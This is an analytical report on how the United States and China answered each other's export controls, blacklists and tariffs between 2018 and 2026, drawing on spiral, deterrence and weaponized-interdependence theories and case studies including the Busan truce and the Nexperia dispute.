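A government choosing whether to retaliate also has to judge what the other side wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways to get this wrong. In the spiral model, each side mainly wants security but mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression, so threats make a frightened adversary more hostile. In the deterrence model, the adversary wants to expand and sees concessions as weakness, so conciliation encourages it. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models choose harmful policies because they wrongly expect the other side to comply.

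If both governments are mainly afraid, the stag hunt, a game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be a better model than the prisoner's dilemma. In a trade version, each government gets 4 if both hold back, 0 if it holds back alone, and 3 if it restricts, whatever the other does. Neither gains by restricting while the other holds back. But holding back makes sense only for a government that is at least 75% confident the other will do the same, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. Two well-meaning governments that each put the odds at 50% would both restrict. Reassurance could lead them both to hold back, whereas a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would take advantage of it.

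Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish spirals driven by misperception from tragic spirals caused by security competition. AI hardware could produce the tragic kind, because an accelerator that improves one side's weapons threatens the other side even when both read each other's intentions correctly. In that case, explaining a listing more clearly would do little to prevent retaliation.

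Jervis's two models are hard to tell apart while both sides are adding restrictions, because a frightened government and an ambitious one may both respond to a blacklisting with one of their own. The models differ when one side eases first, since a frightened government should then ease in return, while an ambitious one should press for more. Such evidence is rare because governments seldom ease restrictions without getting something in exchange.

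### Why states use chokepoints, and how the leverage erodes

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why some states can do so much damage with one rule. Companies seeking efficiency build networks that run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and learn from what passes through (the panopticon effect). China's rare-earth licensing can do both, since applicants have to hand over customer lists. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

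To use a hub against other countries, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as control of the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information from American internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The European Union had potential leverage over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, but had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. By this reasoning, China's new blacklists matter even when they name few important companies, because they give Beijing the legal means to use chokepoints it already had.

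Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to run both ways and lopsided networks to become more balanced. The AI hardware supply chain partly supports both views, since it is lopsided but the United States and China each hold chokepoints. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes Farrell and Newman for leaving out the target's internal politics. A listing might, for example, discredit Chinese managers who preferred American suppliers and strengthen officials who want self-sufficiency. The Chinese government would then respond differently to a second listing than it did to the first.

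Leverage does not guarantee concessions. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that the outcome depends largely on whether the two states expect future conflict. A state that expects to clash with its target again is readier to impose sanctions, because it cares about weakening a rival. But the target is less willing to give in, because a concession today would leave it weaker in the next dispute. Allies threaten each other less often and concede more easily. States therefore use sanctions most readily where they are least likely to win concessions, which is the paradox of the title. A listing that wins no concessions can still serve another purpose, such as delaying a rival's technology.

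One economic approach measures power by who loses more when trade stops. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that Belarus would lose over a tenth of its economic activity in a complete break with Russia, and that Vietnam would lose about as much in a break with China, while Russia and China would each lose 0.6% or less. The paper finds that its measure fits the record of past sanctions. But the measure describes dependence at one moment, and the target can change how dependent it is.

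Suppose a manufacturer would lose $500 million if a foreign government cut off its supplier, and a second source would cost an extra $20 million a year. The second source is worth having if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 4%, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. A manufacturer that puts the risk at 1% will stay with its old supplier. If it sees a competitor lose supplies and raises its estimate to 10%, it will pay for the second source. Once the second source has built a new factory, much of the money is already spent, so the manufacturer may keep buying from it even after the restriction ends.

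Governments can make the same calculation before anyone has threatened them. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models countries that each face a rival able to threaten a trade crisis. Each country sets targets for its strategic supplies in advance, and the right target makes the threat ineffective while restricting trade as little as possible, so a country need not become fully self-sufficient. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) argues that states holding a chokepoint, in turn, resist their customers' efforts to diversify, because their leverage depends on those customers having no alternative.

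Farrell and Newman suggested that using a chokepoint would drive others to avoid it. They thought Washington's initial decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers had prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Citing Drezner, they also thought the greatest danger to American network power was that allies would leave, since allies control important hubs or could build new ones. In AI hardware, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are in that position.

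According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, how fast leverage erodes depends on switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity, as well as on market share. Replacing an accelerator can also mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even when a comparable chip exists. A chokepoint can therefore outlast several rounds of retaliation, and a government may rationally use one it expects to lose.

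These theories lead to different expectations about blacklists.

| Theory | What it predicts about listings | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Each side holds back while it values future trade and expects an answer to any restriction | A side that values future trade starts new restrictions although it expects a costly answer |
| Spiral model | Listings bring larger answers, and easing brings easing | The target responds to firmness with restraint, or to easing with new restrictions |
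| Deterrence model | A credible threat of listing brings restraint, and easing invites further pressure | Firm responses repeatedly bring escalation |
| Weaponized interdependence | States restrict trade where they control a hub and have the laws to use it, and targets try to get round the hub | States with both kinds of power rarely use them, or targets become more dependent after a cut-off |
| Drezner on expected conflict | Rivals list each other often and gain few concessions | Rivals that expect more conflict make large, lasting concessions under pressure |
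| Models of substitution | Using a chokepoint speeds up the search for alternatives, some of which survive after the listing ends | Substitution is no faster after a cut-off than before, or buyers abandon the alternatives when trade resumes |

Two governments might suspend their measures because they have forgiven a mistake, because each fears further retaliation, or because both need time to build substitutes. The truce alone doesn't show which reason applies, but their conduct during it is better evidence. If companies return to their old suppliers and governments cut subsidies for alternatives, both probably expect the truce to last. If spending on substitutes continues at the same pace, the truce may only be postponing the next round of retaliation, and each side would then have less to lose because it would depend less on the other.

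## The exchanges of measures between the United States and China, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The next day China announced a deposit of almost 179% on imports of American sorghum. The deposit was a preliminary ruling in an investigation China had opened in February, shortly after Washington put tariffs on solar panels and washing machines, though its timing made it look like retaliation for the ZTE ban. China dropped the sorghum case in May during trade talks, and Washington lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

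Many of the later exchanges are just as hard to interpret. The table pairs the measures in the main ones and gives the number of days between the announcements.

| First move | Reason given | Answer | Reason given | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2019: US announces Huawei's listing | US security, including alleged sanctions evasion | 31 May 2019: China announces the unreliable entity list | Foreign firms cutting off Chinese ones for non-commercial reasons | 16 |
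| 18 September 2020: US moves to ban WeChat and TikTok | Chinese access to Americans' data | 19 September 2020: China publishes the rules for its list | National interests and fair trade | 1 |
| 7 October 2022: US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Chinese military use | 12 December 2022: China complains to the World Trade Organization | US abuse of export controls | 66 |
| 10 February 2023: US lists six Chinese aerospace organisations | Military balloon programme | 16 February 2023: China lists Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary | Arms sales to Taiwan | 6 |
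| 17 October 2023: US tightens its chip rules | Loopholes in the 2022 rules | 20 October 2023: China requires licences for more graphite products | National security | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: US restricts HBM and lists 140 companies | Chinese military use | 3 December 2024: China bans gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | National security; US abuse of export controls | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: US announces worldwide tariffs | Trade deficits | 4 April 2025: China announces tariffs, rare-earth licences and 27 listings | US tariffs (for the tariffs); national security (for the licences) | 2 |
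| 29 September 2025: US issues the Affiliates Rule | Listed firms buying through subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: China announces its rare-earth package | Military use of rare earths | 10 |
| 9 October 2025: China announces its rare-earth package | Military use of rare earths | 10 October 2025: Trump threatens a 100% tariff and software controls | China's package | 1 |
| 9 June 2026 (date reported): Pentagon expands its list | Links to China's military | 22 June 2026: China lists ten US firms and bars 46 from state procurement | National security; the Pentagon list | 13 |
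| 28 and 31 July 2026: US restricts robots and inverters, then lists 43 firms | Security risks; forced labour | 5 August 2026: China announces a package of five measures | The US measures | 8 and 5 |
| 16 November 2026: US tightens access to AI chips through other countries | Chinese companies getting round existing controls | No countermeasure reported by 5 December | | |

The time between an American measure and the Chinese one that followed is sometimes misleading. China published its rules for the unreliable entity list one day after the American orders on WeChat and TikTok, but it had promised the rules 16 months earlier, so the orders can only have affected when it published them. In October 2022, the United States imposed its broadest chip controls up to then, and China responded only with a legal complaint more than two months later. China had few other tools at the time. It had not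 yet put anyone on the unreliable entity list, and its first licensing rules for gallium were nine months away.

### December 2024

Besides the 140 listings, the Biden administration's December 2024 controls covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking tools. News outlets had reported parts of the plan for months, so Chinese officials had time to prepare a response. China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was also easy to draft, because the country already required licences for all three.

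There is strong evidence that the ban was retaliation. China acted within a day, and a MOFCOM spokesperson complained about American export controls when announcing the ban. It also singled out the United States, unlike the earlier licence requirements.

It is less clear that China's response was proportionate. Gallium shipments to the United States had already stopped, so banning them changed little at first. The threat against resellers in other countries may have been more important.

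China imposed the ban in retaliation for the American measures but later suspended it without getting them lifted. The United States kept its HBM controls after the Busan truce, and China exchanged the suspension for concessions on other issues.

### The tariff spiral of April 2025

President Trump's tariffs of 2 April 2025 included 34% on Chinese goods, on top of 20% from earlier in the year. Two days later China retaliated with a matching 34% tariff, giving the American tariff as its reason. Over the next week the two governments kept raising their tariffs, until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. China then announced that it would ignore further increases, because American goods could no longer sell in China at those prices. In Geneva on 12 May, each side agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points.

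The tariffs of April 2025 are the clearest case in the record of each country's retaliation leading to more from the other. The increases stopped after nine days, when tariffs were already so high that raising them further would have prevented little additional trade.

The rare-earth licences China announced on 4 April are harder to classify. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes them as retaliation for American chip controls. The date suggests that the tariffs prompted them, but MOFCOM's notice cited national security and didn't mention tariffs, the licences apply to every country, and China has kept them through every truce since. MOFCOM had been adding minerals to its licensing system since 2023, so seven rare earths could have been next in an existing programme. The tariffs probably determined when China announced the licences, but China may well have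 introduced them later without the tariffs.

The Geneva agreement soon ran into trouble. Washington accused China of holding back rare-earth licences it had promised. Beijing objected to American guidance, published the day after the agreement, warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules. In late May BIS told the three main vendors of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence.

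Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that Washington had imposed measures when rare earths were not arriving and would lift them as supplies resumed. BIS lifted the software restriction in early July. The restriction fits the definition of retaliation better than most of the Chinese measures do, because its timing, stated reason and removal were all linked to rare earth supplies.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's October package

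The US government introduced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid. Companies had expected such a rule for months, and officials presented it as a way to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries, so it was not obviously retaliation. The Chinese government, however, saw it as a sudden extension of American restrictions to thousands of Chinese companies, just after negotiations that both sides had called constructive.

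China announced its own package ten days later. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls were a lawful improvement to China's export system and that China had described them to other governments in advance. As another reason for the package, the spokesperson cited several new restrictions that Washington had introduced since Madrid, including the Affiliates Rule.

Both explanations may be partly true. Chinese officials must have drafted most of the package before 29 September, because it consisted of six notices with detailed lists of materials, equipment and technologies, and eight of the ten days between the two announcements were a Chinese public holiday. The legal basis for controlling goods made abroad dated from December 2024. However, the package's clause on subsidiaries used the same 50% threshold as the Affiliates Rule. Officials could have added that clause after the American rule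 was announced, or written it earlier because they expected the rule.

BIS also added several Chinese companies to the Entity List on 8 October, American time, hours before the package appeared. The package's six notices could not have been drafted overnight, so this listing probably did not trigger them, although the timing test would suggest it did. MOFCOM responded to the listing separately, with a general promise to take "necessary measures".

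Trump responded to China's package on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the package a "global supply-chain power grab". Trump's tariff was due to start on 1 November, and most of the Chinese measures were due to start in November or December. These delays left time to negotiate, which suggests that neither government wanted only to hurt the other.

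### The Busan truce and what it paused

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause many of their measures for a year from 10 November. According to Ganglani, Trump also agreed to lower tariffs, and China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and to resume buying American soybeans.

Several of the pauses match. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, Beijing suspended its October package, and each suspended the port fees it had imposed on the other's ships. Neither government had to admit that its measures were wrong, and each could restore them if the other restored its own. This resembles tit-for-tat more than a trade agreement, because the threat of renewed restrictions is mainly what keeps the pauses in place.

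The two sides extended the truce by two months as its first year was ending. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the new date in September 2026, around Xi's visit to Washington. Li (2026) reports in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* that MOFCOM listed the extension as one of ten results, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports. Both governments formalized the extension in November. BIS moved the end of its Affiliates Rule suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). China renewed most of its suspensions on 9 November, the day before they expired (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026).

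| Paused measure | Government | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 package on rare earths, industrial diamonds and batteries | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional tariffs on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on American ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
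| Control-list ban on 16 American entities | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Unreliable entity list measures against 11 American firms | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, and stricter graphite checks | China | 27 January 2027 |

The last pause began later than the others, and China renewed it separately on 24 November, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). If the rest of the truce lapsed on 10 January, China would have another 17 days to bargain before the gallium ban returned.

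In April 2025, China put 16 American entities on its export control list, which banned Chinese exporters from sending them dual-use items. China has since suspended the ban, but exporters must still apply for a licence, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Officials review applications case by case and can delay or refuse them.

China's suspension does not cover the April 2025 rare-earth licence requirements, which remain in force. This is easy to miss because news reports often describe the April and October controls together. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), for example, mentions both and then reports that China paused "the measures". China also still requires licences for gallium and germanium, and still bans dual-use exports to the American military.

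The United States has also kept its main controls on advanced chips, HBM and chipmaking tools, and its older Entity List entries, including Huawei's, still apply. Both governments could therefore still add kinds of restrictions that the truce did not mention.

### June 2026: the Pentagon list

In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies, which then contained 188 entities (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). The new names included the online retailer Alibaba, the carmakers BYD and Nio, the battery maker CALB and the robot maker Unitree.

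The law requires the Pentagon to update this list every year, and Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that officials had concluded before the Busan meeting that Alibaba and BYD belonged on it. The update was therefore probably not retaliation, but Chinese officials regarded it as a breach of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing earlier in 2026.

China answered on 22 June, the first working day after a public holiday. MOFCOM put ten American firms on its control list, and the finance ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American firms. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports an exception for goods that American-funded companies make in China. The exception protects foreign investment and Chinese jobs, which suggests that Beijing wanted to limit the damage.

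In its formal notice, MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation, but a spokesperson linked the listings directly to the Pentagon's update. *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, He Yadong, said three days later that the American move had made a response necessary. The procurement ban also resembles the Pentagon list's limits on purchasing.

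Taiwan may have been another motive. Ding and Ma (2026), in *What wrongdoings have the 10 sanctioned US defense firms committed?*, cite Chinese experts who believed the control-list measures targeted companies that help arm the island. Jaia Robotics, which makes underwater drones, had joined an American trade delegation there in 2024, and Red Cat and L3Harris Maritime Services had attended an arms exhibition in 2025. If Taiwan was the main reason, MOFCOM might have listed these firms anyway, with the Pentagon influencing only the date. This would explain the listing of the drone makers better than that of the two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

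China Economic Review's *Tit for tat* (2026) describes China's response as largely symbolic, because American defence companies were unlikely to do business in China anyway. But the Skydio case showed that a company with no Chinese customers can still depend on Chinese parts.

### August 2026: laboratories, drones and forced labour

Two American agencies that had played little part in the chip dispute began the next exchange. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, barred imports of new models of advanced robots and power inverters it considered a security risk. On 31 July the Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to its forced-labour list, which generally bars imports of their goods into the United States. This was the list's largest single expansion, from 144 names to 187, according to China Daily's *US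 blacklisting slammed as destructive bullying* (2026).

The second announcement came one day after Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer about keeping trade relations stable. The 43 companies included a capacitor maker and a snack-food company. Chinese officials saw the timing as bad faith. It is equally plausible that Homeland Security was following its own schedule under a forced-labour law, which the trade negotiators had not agreed to suspend.

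China's response on 5 August had five parts, most of which closely resemble an American measure. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) gives the official reasons.

| American measure | Chinese answer |
|---|---|
| FCC restrictions on Chinese drones | Strict case-by-case review of drone and drone-part exports to the US |
| FCC restrictions on Chinese testing laboratories | Countermeasures against Compliance Testing, an American laboratory |
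| The same laboratory restrictions | Suspension of factory follow-up inspections by American certification bodies |
| FCC restrictions on routers and other equipment | Security investigation into imported printers and copiers with foreign software |
| Forced-labour listings | Countermeasures against six organisations, including the supply-chain data company Altana and the auditor Verité |

The pairing is strong evidence of retaliation, and MOFCOM did not deny it. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused the FCC of repeatedly introducing restrictions since Busan on telecoms services, laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables. By this account, China was responding to nine months of American measures, not only those of late July. The same state-run newspaper's *China retaliates against latest US restrictions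 with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) describes the printer investigation as China's first national security investigation in foreign trade. An investigation can take months, so this one gave Beijing something it could drop in later talks.

The factory inspections are part of China's compulsory certification system, which covers many electrical and consumer products. After a product passes its first tests, inspectors return to the factory to check that it still meets the standard. China's certification bodies had delegated some of these visits to American firms until the government suspended the arrangement. The FCC had restricted Chinese-controlled laboratories because it feared that Beijing could influence their results. Both governments were now excluding inspectors or laboratories because of their nationality, even for products much less sensitive than AI chips.

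The Chinese measures also affected few companies compared with the 43 that Washington had listed. MOFCOM called its measures "generally restrained" but promised more if the United States added restrictions.

### The rule of 16 November and the weeks since

On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centres there that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The department presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing controls, and it was not a response to any recent Chinese measure.

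China's foreign ministry called U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

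The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban rather than let the ban return in response to the new rule.

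By 5 December, 19 days after the American rule, no Chinese countermeasure had been reported. China had taken 13 days to respond to the Pentagon list and five to respond to the forced-labour listings. It may have decided to accept this restriction without retaliating, or it may be waiting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, which gives Beijing a reason to hold back its response.

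### Spiral, stalemate or deterrence

Some analysts see the exchanges of measures as an escalating cycle. China Economic Review describes the June exchange as part of a continuing separation of the two economies and warns that economic standoffs have often preceded more direct confrontations. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade ministry institute, told Tao and Qi that new American restrictions were weakening the basis for cooperation.

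The record up to October 2025 supports this view. China's responses grew from a plan for a blacklist in 2019 to a ban on exporting three metals in 2024, and then to a claim of authority over foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. American measures also expanded, first targeting individual companies such as ZTE, then whole categories of chips, and then thousands of subsidiaries. But each government also had its own reasons to build these controls, so retaliation explains only part of the growth.

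Responses have become smaller since Busan, whereas a spiral should produce larger ones over time. China's responses in June and August 2026 were narrower than its October package, and neither side has reinstated a measure it suspended. American additions to the Entity List have also slowed sharply.

Others believe deterrence is working but disagree about who is deterring whom. Bessent said Trump's threat of a 100% tariff had given him leverage before Busan. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, argued that the August package showed China had a fuller set of tools for resisting outside pressure. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026 while Xi had strengthened his position.

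Deterrence can explain why the most damaging measures remain paused, but not why Washington introduced the Pentagon list, the forced-labour listings and the November rule when it had good reason to expect China to respond. China's threats may have discouraged only the restrictions that would have hurt it most. Some of the American restraint could instead be due to Trump's interest in a trade deal.

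The period since Busan is best described as a managed stalemate, in which both governments keep adding smaller restrictions but renew the pauses on the larger ones. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls the truce a "ceasefire" and told Ganglani that the main issue was what it would take to extend it beyond January. He thought the leaders might negotiate right up to the deadline. Rao (2026), in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*, similarly describes mostly conciliatory language alongside a harsher reality.

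The stalemate is also becoming less secure. The first truce lasted a year and its extension only two months, which gives companies less time to rely on it and officials more deadlines at which to threaten each other. If both governments renew again in January after November's American rule, they will have shown that they can separate a serious dispute over chips from the rest of the truce. If China instead lets its October package return, the exchange would resume with far larger restrictions than either side has added since Busan.

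## Companies in third countries caught between two sets of rules

Suppose a German company sells vacuum pumps to a Chinese chip plant, and the pumps contain enough American technology to fall under US export rules. If BIS puts the plant's owner on the Entity List, the German company needs an American licence to keep selling, which officials will probably refuse. But Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies. If the supplier stops deliveries, its customer can sue in a Chinese court and the Chinese government can blacklist it. A third-country firm, based in neither the United States nor China but subject to the rules of both, may be unable to comply with both.

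A Singaporean shipping line lost a case in Shanghai over its refusal to carry goods made by a company on the Entity List. It had agreed to carry them for a Hong Kong company before it learned who made them, according to Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View* (2026). The court ordered it to complete the voyage, but the carrier took the cargo back to Shanghai and argued that it feared American penalties, China Justice Observer reports. The court rejected this defence. It awarded the full value of the goods, 4.99 million yuan (about $730,000), and held that Article 12 applies whatever the contract says about sanctions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions* (2026).

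The carrier may have gone further than American law required, since the Entity List does not generally stop anyone from carrying a listed company's products. Squire Patton Boggs warns that Chinese courts may increasingly see this kind of over-compliance as discrimination. Cautious companies therefore face legal risk in China even where the two countries' laws don't conflict.

### The supplier's options

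| Option | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|
| Stop supplying the customer | Lost sales, a suit under Article 12, a Chinese blacklisting |
| Keep supplying without a licence | American fines, and possibly an Entity List entry for the supplier |
| Apply for an American licence | Delay and probable refusal |
| Design out the American content | Redesign costs, wasted if a foreign direct product rule still applies |
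| Move the China business into a separate company | Duplicate plants and staff, and less control over technology |
| End the contract for a commercial reason | A Chinese court may treat the reason as a pretext |

Most suppliers have more to fear from Washington than from Beijing. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei without licences, and losing access to American tools could cost a chip supplier much more than a fine. Suppose the German company earns €40 million a year from the listed customer and €300 million from other Chinese customers, and that €2 billion of its sales depend on American technology. If it keeps supplying the listed customer and there is a 5% chance that Washington cuts off its access to that technology, the expected loss is €100 million. If it stops, it loses the €40 million, and a 10% chance of losing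 its other Chinese sales adds €30 million, so stopping is cheaper at €70 million. But if the chance of Chinese punishment rises to 25%, stopping costs €115 million and the company does better to keep supplying. China can change companies' decisions by enforcing its laws more often, without raising its penalties.

So far, Chinese courts have had the most power over companies whose property they can seize. In the first suit under Article 12, a Swiss company withheld $11.86 million from a Chinese company because of another country's sanctions. The Chinese company had a court in Nanjing arrest a ship and then claimed 86 million yuan, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). The Swiss company put up $14 million to free the ship and settled. Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China's Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework* attributes the outcome partly to the Swiss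 company's valuable assets in China and its decision not to contest the court's jurisdiction. It would have been harder to enforce a claim against a supplier with no plants, stock or unpaid invoices in China.

Debevoise advises multinationals to review their contracts, supply-chain audits and public statements. If a company announces that it is dropping a Chinese customer because of American rules, the customer can use that announcement as its best evidence against the company.

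### Nexperia: from the listing to the export ban

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other cheap, basic chips used in nearly every car. It grew out of Philips's chip division, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. In late 2023, after several governments had questioned its ownership, Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help it win recognition as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). They wanted an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder, but Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech and ran Nexperia, refused.

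BIS listed Wingtech in December 2024, citing a risk that it would divert goods to the Chinese military, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The listing did not cover Nexperia because it was a separate subsidiary. American officials nevertheless discussed Nexperia with Dutch diplomats in June 2025, when Washington was considering the Affiliates Rule. "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" for Nexperia to qualify for an exemption, according to minutes of the meeting that ABC 17 News quotes from Dutch court papers.

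The Affiliates Rule appeared on 29 September 2025 and covered Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management, but did not nationalise the company. On 1 October, at the request of Nexperia's European managers, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang. It then put all but one of the company's shares under a temporary administrator.

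MOFCOM responded within days by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting. This met all the usual tests for retaliation, though the target was the Netherlands rather than the United States.

Washington's part in causing the Dutch intervention is harder to establish. The minutes and the one-day gap suggest that the American rule mattered. The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the intervention "robbery in legal disguise". But Karremans told parliament that no other country had put pressure on him. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the intervention to improper transfers of money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and describes the court case as entirely separate from the minister's order.

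The court papers support part of the Dutch account. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of them. The judges said his conduct "bordered on recklessness". His managers might have gone to court over this even without any American rule. But the approaching sanctions also drove the quarrel over who should run the company, because removing Zhang was a way to escape them. Even if the Affiliates Rule did not create the dispute, it probably determined when the Dutch acted and made a compromise with Zhang less likely.

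### What the ban did to carmakers

Nexperia's largest factory is in Hamburg, but it sent most of its chips to China for packaging. China could therefore cut off chips made in Germany by stopping the last stage of production. According to electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025), the German car industry's association warned of imminent stoppages. *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* reported that Honda had suspended production at a plant in Mexico and adjusted it in the United States and Canada, and that Nissan said it had enough chips only until early November.

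S&P Global (2025) estimated that Nexperia had only about 5% of the market for these simple automotive chips by revenue, though a much larger share by number. Other companies make equivalents, but Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) cited sources who said Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch might need months to switch, because carmakers test a new part before putting it in a vehicle. Market share by value was a poor guide to the damage, as it was with gallium.

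The American and Chinese leaders dealt with the immediate shortage at Busan, with no Dutch official present. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) reported that MOFCOM exempted chips for civilian use from its export curbs in early November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called China's steps a show of goodwill.

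By then the company had split. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them, and the Chinese managers had begun running the plant independently. When reporters asked about the plant's low wafer stocks, MOFCOM pointed to the exemptions it had already granted. Lifting the export ban could not restore supply while the two halves of the company refused to deal with each other.

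### Two courts, opposite orders

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found signs that, "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", he had changed Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court also stressed that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owned the shares and had lost its voting majority only for the duration of the case.

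Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), it used Article 12 to claim 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from three companies in the Nexperia group and three Dutch executives. Earlier Article 12 cases concerned companies that had broken contracts. Wingtech instead wants to hold its own subsidiary liable for obeying Dutch government and court orders, as Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (2026) points out. If Wingtech wins, a European company could face damages in China for complying with a judgment in its own country. Nexperia says its managers went to court only to stop severe mismanagement.

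A Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment-making affiliate ITEC, and the freeze lasts until August 2029, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion, accusing it of building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejected the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

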